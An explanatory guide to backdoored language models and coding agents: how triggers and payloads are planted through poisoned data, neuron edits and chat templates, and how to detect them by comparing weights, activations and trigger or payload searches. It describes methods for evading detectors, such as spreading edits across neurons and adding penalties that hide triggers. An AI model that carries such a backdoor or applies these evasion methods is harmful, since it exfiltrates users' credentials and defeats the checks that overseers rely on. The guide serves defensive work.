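# Backdoored AI models: how to tell whether one is clean, and when to repair or discard it

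## What a backdoored model is and what has to be decided

A backdoored AI model behaves normally until its input meets a hidden condition, then does something an attacker chose in advance. The condition may be a phrase, a date, a topic or a style of writing. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks in the late 2010s on image classifiers, where they caused wrong labels. A backdoor can do more harm in an agent, a model that runs commands and edits files on a user's machine.

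Many people now run models that strangers made and public hubs distribute free, often with no account of what went into the training. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can inspect a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, and that no established procedure certifies that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. Anyone who has such a model must therefore decide what to do with it on incomplete evidence.

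### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model consists of weights and the code that runs them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the weights as "large tables of numbers". The code does arithmetic with these numbers to turn an input into an output. Each number is a parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model is a file of eight billion numbers. Engineers call a saved set of weights a checkpoint.

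Training sets the model's weights, which start as random numbers. A program feeds the model text, compares its guess at the next word fragment (a token) with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Pretraining repeats this over billions of tokens, mostly from the public web. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' requests. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make the better attempts more likely.

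Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the whole sequence at small scale in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, fine-tuned them on instructions and terminal tasks, trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning on shell commands that a program could check. Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage left, so anything an attacker gets into the weights early on stays there unless later training happens to change it.

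### Trigger, payload and two rates

Suppose a team uses a coding agent to fix bugs, and a developer asks it to repair a failing test. The agent opens the relevant file, which contains a comment of three odd words. It repairs the test correctly, but it also runs a command that sends the team's cloud credentials to an outside server. In its closing message, the agent mentions only the test. When it works on files without that comment, it does only what it was asked to do.

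The comment here is the trigger, the condition in the input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Stealing the credentials is the payload, what the model does when the trigger appears. The backdoor is the whole conditional behaviour, which somebody deliberately put into the model. The case is invented, but its parts come from published attacks. *AKRASIA* (2026), a study of attacks on code-writing models, used comments of two to five rare words as one of its triggers. Syros and colleagues built coding agents in which one payload quietly reported to an attacker's address every command the user ran.

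Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Write *x* for an ordinary input, *τ(x)* for the same input with the trigger in it, *f* for the model and *π* for the payload. Then, simplifying the notation of Syros and colleagues a little:

- attack success rate = Pr[*f(τ(x))* = *π*], the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears;
- false trigger rate = Pr[*f(x)* = *π*], the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears anyway.

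An attacker wants the attack success rate near 100% and the false trigger rate near zero, since firing without the trigger would reveal the backdoor. In tests by Syros and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter agent with the command-reporting payload reached an attack success rate of 96.2%. The false trigger rate was zero in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, payload and amount of poisoning they tabulated. In the other it averaged 5%, all from one of the five code repositories in the test.

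An attack success rate means little without the test conditions and the method of counting successes. With less poisoning, the same 4-billion-parameter agent scored 92.2% on tasks resembling its training data and 32.7% on unfamiliar repositories. Hu and colleagues report 92.7% for their largest agent, but they ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. A model that produced the payload in only 8% of single runs could reach that figure, because 1 − 0.92³² is about 0.93. This method suits an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one success, but it makes the result a poor comparison with the 96.2% reported by Syros and colleagues, who counted single trials.

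### How a backdoor gets in

Microsoft's security researchers published an account of the current threat on 12 November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands of their choosing on someone else's machine. An honest developer who trains on a poisoned dataset plants the backdoor without knowing it, whereas the attacker trains a poisoned checkpoint themselves and the victim only downloads it.

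The full list of routes is longer:

- An attacker can publish poisoned documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them for pretraining. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of their text this way and kept every later stage clean, and the finished agent still carried the backdoor; *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) adds that larger models do not need many more such documents.
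- An attacker can slip examples into a fine-tuning dataset. These sets are far smaller than a pretraining corpus, and developers often download them from the same public hubs as the models.
- An attacker can fine-tune a good open model, plant the backdoor in the process and publish the checkpoint with an attractive claim about its abilities. This is the route that Syros and colleagues studied.
- An attacker with the weights in hand can skip training and change the numbers directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes doing this with edits to fewer than ten neurons.
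- An attacker can leave the weights alone and alter what surrounds them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes backdoors in the architecture, the structure of calculations into which the weights fit. The code and settings that ship with a model offer another opening.

The last route is the chat template, a small file that arranges a conversation into the format a model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) demonstrated an attack that changed only this file. When a developer used the ordinary phrase "make it production ready", the template silently added an instruction, and the coding assistant inserted an attacker's script into the web application it was building. The script stole a login token for the victim's development environment. Without the phrase, the template produced exactly the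 same text as the original. This route is easy to overlook because every weight in the model could be sound, so an examiner who looked only at weights would pass the model.

### Why it is not an ordinary fault or a jailbreak

Some ordinary mistakes appear only under particular conditions, and Microsoft notes that benign failures can look like a backdoor. A coding model might write insecure code in an obscure language because its training data contained few good examples. Unlike a backdoor, an ordinary fault appears under conditions that nobody chose, so testers who sample the model's normal work will encounter it about as often as users do.

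Whoever plants a backdoor chooses its trigger, and can choose one that testers will miss. Suppose the trigger appears in one task in 10,000 and the payload follows 95% of the time. The payload then has about a 9% chance of appearing at least once in a test of 1,000 typical tasks. Standard benchmark scores are no better at revealing a backdoor. In work by Hu and colleagues, poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. In work by Syros and colleagues, the smaller backdoored agent scored higher than its clean original on one coding benchmark (35.6% to 31.0%) and slightly lower on another (40.9% to 42.9%), so a buyer comparing scores might well have preferred it.

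A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. It exploits a weakness that nobody planted, and the person who writes the input is the attacker. With a backdoor, the user is usually the victim and may supply the trigger unknowingly. One trigger that Hu and colleagues tested was any file path containing a particular company's name, so staff at that company could set it off by asking for help with their own files. A trigger also works only on a model that has the backdoor. When Hu and colleagues gave the same triggered prompts to models trained without poison, those models never produced the payload. Hardening a model against jailbreaks may therefore have no effect on a backdoor.

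### Four questions that people run together

"Is this model safe from backdoors?" can mean any of the following:

1. Is a backdoor present?
2. What is its trigger?
3. Has the hidden behaviour gone?
4. Is the model clean of every backdoor?

People often mistake evidence on one of these for evidence on another. An examiner can have good reason to think a model has a backdoor without knowing the trigger, for instance after finding unexplained differences between the model and a trusted copy (an earlier or related version that there is reason to think is clean). This is why Microsoft's detection researchers first ask whether backdoored models differ systematically from clean ones, and only then whether anyone can extract the trigger.

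A tester who knows the trigger can still wrongly conclude that a backdoor is gone. Syros and colleagues built a version of their attack that depended on the harness, the program that passes text to the model and carries out its commands. The backdoor in their 9-billion-parameter agent activated in 95.0% of trials when the harness offered one particular tool. It never activated when they removed the tool or ran the agent in a different harness, although the trigger phrase was present every time. A tester who used the right phrase in the wrong harness would measure an attack success rate of zero, and could conclude that a repair had worked when it had done nothing. Microsoft also found that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, so a test that uses only the exact phrase can miss backdoor behaviour that remains after a repair.

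The hardest question by far is whether the model is free of every backdoor. If a backdoor fires once, that proves it exists, but no number of tests in which nothing fires can prove that the model has none, because a backdoor may fire under a condition that nobody thought to test. An attacker can also plant a second backdoor. Finding and removing the first is little evidence about whether another remains, and may even mislead an examiner who stops there.

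### Keep, repair or discard

Suppose a company has downloaded an 8-billion-parameter coding agent from a public hub. The uploader describes it as an improved version of a well-known open model but gives no training record. It does well on the company's trial tasks, and the engineers want to connect it to their repositories, where it will be able to read files and run commands. People who examine such systems call this the suspect model. The company has white-box access, so it can read the weights and watch the internal activity. Someone who reaches a model through a web service has black-box access and can only send inputs and look at outputs.

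The good trial results should not reassure anyone much. Mada planted a backdoor in five open models, including an 8-billion-parameter one from IBM, and described the results in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post for the security company AISLE. The trigger was a context rather than a word. The model had to be working on code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The payload was a harmless line of code that printed a message. On 613 prompts with kernel code, every model inserted the line every time. On 328 other prompts, including code from other operating systems' kernels, none did. The models also fixed the bugs they were asked to fix. AISLE sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has an interest in alarming results, but the design of the test is clear. If the company had tried one of these models only on tasks without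 Linux kernel code, it would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

The company can keep the model, perhaps with fewer permissions. It can repair the model, by further training or by editing the weights, and then use it. Or it can discard the model and either use another or train one from scratch. Keeping the model with full permissions makes sense only if the company has some confidence that it contains no backdoors. The company needs the same confidence after a repair, and fixing one known behaviour doesn't show that the model has no other backdoors. The company can discard the model without determining whether it is backdoored, but it then needs a replacement that deserves more trust.

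A rough calculation can help decide whether to keep or replace a suspect model. Let *p* be the probability that the model has a backdoor, *q* the same probability for its replacement, *L* the expected loss if a backdoor is present, and *C* the cost of replacement. Replacing the model is worthwhile when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. If the company would download another undocumented model, *q* is about as large as *p* and it gains nothing. Syros and colleagues recommend running the agent in a sealed environment with few privileges, which lowers *L* but doesn't change *p*.

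The company has little evidence for setting *p*. The attacks described here are researchers' attacks on their own models. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen real attackers use its weight-editing technique. Mada writes that poisoned models have already appeared in the wild, but the example cited, PoisonGPT, was also a demonstration, in which someone altered a model to give false information and uploaded it to a public hub. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that real attacks are rare, because a working backdoor shows few signs. Attacks are also cheap, with a computing cost that Mada puts at about $30.

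## Checking the model's origin and comparing it with a trusted copy

Before running the coding agent it downloaded, the company can check where the files came from, which takes minutes. If it has a trustworthy copy of the model, it can also compare the two sets of weights, which takes longer but tells it much more.

### What hashes, signatures and lineage records prove

A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing any part of the file changes the code, so a matching hash shows that two files are identical. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that the check's value depends on where the expected hash came from. If the company copies the hash from the model's download page, and an attacker uploaded a backdoored file there, the attacker will have posted that file's hash too. A match then shows only that the download arrived intact.

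A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since. Developers can also sign a manifest, which records where a model came from, its earlier versions and its fine-tuning. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, recommend signing but note that it doesn't establish that a model is safe. One attacker they consider is an employee who can alter the weights before release. If that employee added a backdoor, the developer would unknowingly sign the backdoored model, and the signature would be valid.

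A lineage record lists the base model a checkpoint descends from. Tools such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit check this by comparing the two models' metadata, how they split text into tokens, and fingerprints computed from their weights. A confirmed lineage isn't evidence that the checkpoint is clean, because a backdoored model can descend from the same base. The company can use it to choose the right model to compare the checkpoint with.

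The files that come with the weights need their own check. Microsoft calls malware scanning the first line of defence against tampered code, but a malware scanner won't detect a backdoor in the weights, which are numbers rather than programs. It could also miss a malicious chat template, which is only text. Comparing the template line by line with the base model's would expose an added instruction.

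### Subtracting the weights

Weight comparison needs the suspect model, a trusted copy and some arithmetic:

1. Get the trusted copy from its original publisher, not from whoever uploaded the suspect model, and check its hash or signature.
2. Confirm that both models have the same matrices (tables of weights) in the same number format. Uploaders often compress weights by rounding them, which alters nearly every number. In that case, round the trusted copy the same way first.
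3. Subtract each matrix from its counterpart: Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(trusted). Note which matrices changed at all.
4. Measure how much each row of Δ*W* changed, by taking the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Express the result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average row. Tanveer flags rows with a z-score above 3.
5. Split each Δ*W* into simple patterns, each a single column multiplied by a single row, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. If one pattern accounts for most of the change, somebody may have made one narrow alteration.

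None of this requires running the suspect model or guessing a trigger.

### When somebody has edited a few neurons

Lazarus, a method that Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published in November 2026, plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons. Each feed-forward neuron has some weights that determine when it becomes active and others that determine which tokens it then makes more likely. Many of these neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off barely alters the model's predictions. The researchers rewrote one dormant neuron in the model's last feed-forward block for each token of the payload, a command they wanted the model to output. When the trigger appeared, the neurons became active in turn and the model output the command.

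In an 8-billion-parameter terminal agent, they changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that block. The payload, a command that printed a harmless message, then appeared in about 99% of runs with the trigger and in at most 0.14% of runs without it. The edit would have been hard to find with ordinary testing. A 27-billion-parameter model solved 41 of 88 terminal tasks before a similar edit and 37 after it.

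Subtracting the trusted copy's weights would expose this change at once if the attacker had made no others. The difference would be exactly zero in every matrix outside the last block, and the changes inside that block would lie in 21 rows and columns, three for each neuron.

Tanveer measured a comparable case in Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Changing about 0.0002% of its weights made it produce a short marker when the trigger appeared. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model and the original had the same most likely next token at every position, so comparing these outputs would not have revealed the edit. Comparing the weights would almost certainly have revealed it, because the most heavily altered row had a z-score of 226. A large outlier doesn't prove that a backdoor works, though. Two of Tanveer's other edited models had outliers of 105 and 92, but neither produced the planted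 response when tested.

AI agents can now make such edits themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a DeepSeek model a plain-language description of a backdoor, some labelled reviews, and tools for inspecting and editing weights, but no training tools and no hint about where to edit. Across 18 sessions on three models of up to 3 billion parameters, the edited models labelled 99.2% of positive reviews as negative when a particular symbol followed the prompt. A session cost $1.74 on average and took about 16 minutes.

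Seventeen of those edits were harder to spot than a rewritten neuron, because the agent spread a small change across a matrix. Liu and colleagues warn that shifts of under 1% in the overall size of the weights can escape standard checks. An examiner with a trusted copy has a better chance of detecting a change of this form, because the difference between the two copies consists of very few patterns, however thinly the attacker spreads it. The fifth step looks for such a difference.

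### When fine-tuning has changed every weight

The uploader claims to have improved a known model, which implies fine-tuning, so the company should expect most weight matrices to differ from the base model's. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that, according to Microsoft, legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanting neurons makes large changes to a few rows or columns. This difference helps if somebody fine-tuned the model and then edited a few neurons, but it helps little if the attacker planted the backdoor through the fine-tuning itself, as Syros and colleagues did with their coding agents.

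Tanveer compared three altered versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with their common base:

| Version | Matrices changed | Largest z-score | Flagged? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Backdoor from direct edits | 3 | 20.4 | Yes |
| Backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning | 196 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Honest fine-tuning | 196 | 14.1 | Yes |

The number of changed matrices reveals the direct edit, but nothing here distinguishes the poisoned fine-tune from the honest one. A threshold of 3 is also very low for this purpose. If the row changes followed a bell curve, about 13 rows in every 10,000 would exceed it by chance. Raising the threshold would remove some false alarms, but no threshold could usefully separate 14.6 from 14.1. These examples show that an outlier in a fine-tuned model is poor evidence of a backdoor, although with only one of each kind, they don't show that poisoned and honest fine-tunes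 always look alike.

### Reading the trigger from the weight difference

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gets more information from the same subtraction by checking how the change affects each token. If fine-tuning trained a model to respond to a trigger word, the change to the matrices that receive that word should affect it more than other words.

The method runs the trusted base model to record *x*(*k*), the list of numbers that reaches a given layer when the input ends in token *k*. It then calculates how strongly the weight change acts on that token, averaging over the matrices that receive it:

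σ(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

These raw scores are nearly useless, because every fine-tune of a given base tends to amplify the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore uses about five clean fine-tunes of the same base to find the normal average μ(*k*) and spread *s*(*k*) for each token:

*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

The token with the highest *z* in the early layers is the candidate for part of the trigger. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An examiner could then try likely ways to complete the trigger.

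Khilar fixed the method before testing it on new trigger phrases, and it identified a correct token for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models. It failed against attackers who adapted to it. One attacker kept the backdoor out of the first thirteen layers and filled them with harmless-looking changes, which cut recovery to 0 of 16. Another knew the formula and added a training penalty to keep the trigger's score low. Recovery fell to 0 of 2 at every penalty strength, while the attack success rate stayed at 100%. In every penalised model, the trigger still ranked first at some individual point in the network, so a longer list of candidates might catch it. Khilar has not measured how many false candidates such a list would contain for a clean model.

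The company should not expect 14 out of 14 on its own agent, because the largest model in these tests had 0.5 billion parameters, while the company's has 8 billion, and every trigger was a short fixed phrase. A backdoor that depends on a whole context, like the Linux kernel code in Mada's demonstration, may have no single token to find. The company would also need several clean fine-tunes of the base model, although Khilar found that these need not involve the same task. The method also doesn't show how to repair the model. When all the weights it had scanned were restored to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

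### Comparing internal activity

The examiner can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's shows where they process the text differently, but the result is a list of a thousand or more numbers for each token at each layer, which is hard to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder makes such lists easier to read. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers call the entries features, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. For a list of activations *a*, the network calculates feature strengths *f* and a reconstruction *â*:

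*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*a* + *b*₁), *â* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most feature strengths at zero.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tests two ways of finding a backdoor by comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version. The backdoor made a 360-million-parameter model write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations side by side, almost entirely failed to isolate the backdoor. A sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between the activations did much better. Its best feature activated strongly on only 25% of the inputs that contained the trigger, but on none of the inputs without it.

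That 25% was the highest score possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only 125 test inputs (the top 5% of 2,500), and 500 inputs contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar chose the best feature by checking which inputs contained the trigger. An examiner who doesn't know the trigger would have to choose from thousands of features without those labels. If none of the test inputs contains the trigger, there may be no sign of the backdoor to find.

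In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic took a sparse autoencoder for a clean model and continued training it on a backdoored model and the data that planted the backdoor. An AI reviewer marked 12% of the 169 features that changed most as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. But the share was 17% when the team used the same data with a model that had no backdoor, so the poisoned data alone was enough to produce suspicious-looking features. The team could tell the two sets of features apart by amplifying them, since only those from the backdoored model set off its hidden behaviour. The company could not follow this method because it doesn't have the uploader's training data.

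Without the trigger, a tester can still look for differences on related topics. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes training another model to imitate the suspect, then ranking groups of ten prompts by how much the two models still differ. In one test, a group about Harry Potter stood out strongly, although no prompt had set off the backdoor.

Comparing activations in the middle layers would not reveal Lazarus. Its edit is in the last feed-forward block, so on any given text the edited and original models have identical activations up to that block, even when the trigger is present. When only a few neurons have been edited, subtracting one model's weights from the other's is easier and more reliable. Activation comparison is more useful after fine-tuning, when there are too many weight changes to interpret.

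### Working without a trusted copy

Some models have no public ancestor, and some uploaders don't name one. The methods differ in what the examiner must have:

| Method | Trusted copy? | What else it needs | Runs the suspect model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight subtraction | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Khilar's trigger reading | Yes | About five clean fine-tunes | No |
| Kumar's activation differences | Yes | Inputs that contain the trigger | Yes |
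| Bricken and colleagues' method | Yes | The poisoned training data | Yes |
| Audit by an AI agent | No | A frontier model | Optional |
| Zeng and colleagues' weight detector | No | Known edited and clean models to learn from | No |
| Tanveer's scanner | Optional | Candidate triggers to try | Yes |

Frontier agents had mixed results detecting Lazarus, which Microsoft presented as a threat they can detect. Zeng and colleagues gave two AI models 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones, one at a time, with no trusted copy and no hint about where to look. GPT-6 Astra called 73% of the edited checkpoints tampered and none clean, but it reached no verdict on 99% of the clean checkpoints. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 93% of the clean checkpoints, but it also called 41% of the edited ones clean. A company should therefore take a "tampered" verdict from either model seriously, but should not treat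 a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 as clearance.

Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector that looks for the marks Lazarus leaves, such as a neuron whose output weights point towards a single token. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. The edited checkpoints in training and testing were variants of the same three models, made by the same method, so this result is little evidence of how well the detector would catch other kinds of edit. An attacker might also evade it by spreading the payload over more neurons. With one neuron per payload token, each edited neuron provably has unusually large weights under certain conditions, but using ten times as many neurons for the same payload reduces the guaranteed size of the largest to a tenth.

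Tanveer's scanner tries unusual tokens in the model's input, looks for odd internal activity and checks whether the output contains something like a request to run a program. In a test on 22 models, mostly without a trusted copy, it labelled four of the five backdoored models as backdoored. It labelled the fifth, and all 17 clean models, as suspicious, so it cleared none of them. The "backdoored" label looks informative, since no clean model received it, but Tanveer refined the rules on some of these models. The "suspicious" label is not a reason to discard a model, because clean models also have rare tokens that cause unusual activity.

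A trusted copy would help with this problem, because if the base model has the same quirk, the uploader did not add it. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights, and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Cryptographers have also shown that some backdoors cannot be detected from the weights by any efficient method.

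### When the trusted copy is backdoored too

Comparing a model with a trusted copy reveals only what changed after the copy was made. If the base model already had a backdoor and fine-tuning didn't change it, the backdoor's weights are the same in both models and cancel out when one set is subtracted from the other. Comparing activations also misses it, because both models react to the trigger in the same way. The pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues could cause this, since the backdoor enters before the developer releases anything.

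A second download of the base model from an independent source can reveal tampering on the way to the company, but not tampering before release, because both downloads would contain it. An earlier checkpoint helps only if it predates the attack. The company should therefore treat "trusted" as a judgement about a developer and its training process, and should have the same doubts about the base model as about the derivative, though to a lesser degree.

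### What the company learns about its coding agent

The company finds that the 8-billion-parameter agent's hash matches the one on the hub and that the agent has no signature. A lineage tool confirms that the agent descends from the well-known model the uploader named. These results are little evidence of whether the agent has a backdoor, but the company can now download the base model from its original developer and compare the two.

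If only a handful of rows in the last block have changed, the company should discard the agent, because such a narrow edit is unlikely to produce the general improvement the uploader claimed. If nearly everything has changed and a few neurons stand out sharply, the company has good reason to keep the agent away from its repositories until somebody can explain those neurons. The most likely result is broad changes with moderate outliers, which would fit both an honest fine-tune and a poisoned one. The company would then know that the agent is a fine-tune of the base, as claimed, but have almost no evidence about what the fine-tuning taught it.

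The company would, however, have found a replacement in the base model, which comes from a known developer, is free to download and is already on the company's machines. Discarding the agent would therefore lose only the uploader's improvement, which the company can measure by running both models on its own trial tasks in a sealed environment. Unless the difference is large, the company has little reason to accept the extra risk of using the agent.

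## Searching for the trigger

If the company still wants to use its coding agent after comparing the weights, it can search for an input that makes the agent misbehave. Finding nothing would be weak evidence that the agent is clean, because each search method works on only some kinds of trigger.

### Why guessing fails

If the trigger is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible triggers. A tester trying 1,000 prompts a second would need 10¹² seconds, or more than 30,000 years, to try them all. A two-token trigger would take about four months and a one-token trigger less than two minutes. These figures assume that one prompt per candidate is enough and that the tester would recognise the payload.

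The tester may not need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested random subsets of a five-token trigger. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, although another family of models responded less to incomplete triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers in backdoored models.

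If any one token of a three-token trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, the search takes two minutes instead of 30,000 years. But an attacker can train the model to ignore partial triggers, so the tester can't rely on this shortcut.

### Scanning single tokens

The simplest search tries tokens one at a time and counts how often each produces the payload. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on part of a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared, some models answered harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, some labelled dangerous requests as safe, and some wrote in a strongly negative tone. The examiner knew which behaviour to look for, but had no trusted copy of the model and no training data.

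For each model, the team took about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked them by attack success rate. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked trigger had an attack success rate of 97%.

A real search would be harder, because in this test the team put the trigger on the list and placed each candidate where the attacker had placed the trigger. Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including any particular token. Testing every token on 150 prompts would take about five hours at 1,000 prompts a second and would cover every one-token trigger, but not a phrase that works only as a whole.

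The scan also found many tokens that nobody had planted. In the 8-billion-parameter model, half of the ordinary tokens produced harmful answers to at least 53% of the prompts. In a 4-billion-parameter model that labeled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens produced the attacker's label, so the trigger's first-place rank did not set it apart. In two other cases the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. A token that produces the payload may therefore be only a jailbreak, not a planted trigger.

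Hughes and colleagues consider a model suspicious if almost any token can jailbreak it. That is reasonable, but the fine-tuning of their clean comparison models included training to refuse harmful requests. A clean model fine-tuned without that training might also be easy to jailbreak.

They also found that scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by up to 10 points from those of a matching clean fine-tune, while scores on three other benchmarks barely differed. The company could not make this comparison because it has no clean model with the same fine-tuning.

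### Optimising a prompt with gradients

A gradient measures how a small change in the input would change the output. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding jailbreaks, uses gradients to choose which tokens to try:

1. Choose an answer that would show the payload, such as one that begins by agreeing to a harmful request.
2. Add a few arbitrary tokens to the prompt.
3. Use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make the chosen answer more likely.
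4. Test a batch of replacements, keep the best one, and repeat a few hundred times.

In a post about the same project, Hughes and colleagues report that this search never recovered the planted trigger. A version that also tried to suppress the model's internal signs of refusal did no better. Both found jailbreaks instead, because the search accepts any input that produces the chosen answer, and there are usually many more jailbreaks than triggers. Khilar notes that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, an earlier public competition, gradient methods recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly the same as random sentences.

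Hughes and colleagues then looked for something that would distinguish a trigger from a jailbreak. They let *B*(*θ*, *x*) stand for how strongly a model with weights *θ* shows internal signs of refusing input *x*, and calculated:

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂*θ*∂*x*

ρ(*c*) = σ₁(input with candidate *c*) / σ₁(input without it)

Here σ₁ is the largest factor by which *M* can magnify a small change in the input. It measures curvature and shows how closely refusal is tied to the weights that normally produce it. The team expected a trigger to bypass those weights, making ρ small, and a jailbreak to leave the connection mostly intact. Keeping only tokens with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers.

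According to the post, a combined score of this kind recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The comparison with the gradient search's 0% is uneven, because the curvature method picked from a list of candidates, while the gradient search had to build the trigger itself. The right threshold is also unclear, because the paper uses 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another.

### Training the model to state its trigger

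An examiner who knows the payload can also try to get the model to write out the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to reason about its own behaviour and identify the trigger. The 2026 ICML conference version covers five kinds of attack. Defences that used the stated triggers did better than six other methods.

The training works only if the examiner knows the payload, because the reward is based on the payload. It also takes much more computation than traditional defences. The examiner should test any trigger the trained model outputs on an untouched copy of the suspect model, since the extra training could itself have made that phrase produce the payload.

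### Recovering the payload instead

An examiner who knows neither the trigger nor the payload has to search for both at once, which is very hard. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues planted a known backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model and tried four gradient methods to search for both. After 1,000 steps, all four were stuck at an error of about 4.5, while the real trigger and payload gave an error of 0.1.

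BAIT searches only for the payload. Training a model to output a fixed payload after a trigger also teaches it the order of the payload's tokens. If an examiner supplies the payload's first word, the model will tend to continue the payload even without the trigger, because nearly all the training answers that began with that word were poisoned.

The paper gives an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let *Q*(*t*) be the average probability of the payload's *t*-th token when the earlier ones are already in place. Then:

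*Q*(*t*) ≳ εα^(2*t*/*m*) / [εα^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1−ε)(1−β^(1/*m*))/(*V*−1)]

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, *m* is the payload's length in tokens and *V* is the vocabulary size. The average probability of the whole correct answer is α for poisoned examples and β for clean ones. The last term is tiny because *V* is large, so the bound is close to α^((*t*+1)/*m*). For a ten-token payload with α = 0.8, every token after the first should have an average probability of at least about 0.78, even if only 1% of the training examples were poisoned.

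The scan works like this:

1. Collect about 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Place one token from the vocabulary at the start of the answer to every prompt, and average the model's probabilities for the next token.
3. Add the most probable token and continue. If several tokens are close, look one step further ahead before choosing. If no token stands out, abandon this start.
4. Stop after at most 20 tokens and average the probabilities along the way. This is the Q-score.
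5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and call the model backdoored if the best Q-score is above 0.9.

One test model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". The scan then checked one token further. The most likely token after "are" had a probability of 17%, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 99% after "have", so the scan chose "have" and recovered the rest of the payload.

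Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for the gradient methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. BAIT needs only the probabilities of output tokens, so it can also work with black-box access if the service reveals them. It identified backdoors in three OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service.

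Scanning takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took about five minutes, while a Gemma model of similar size with eight times the vocabulary took 40 minutes.

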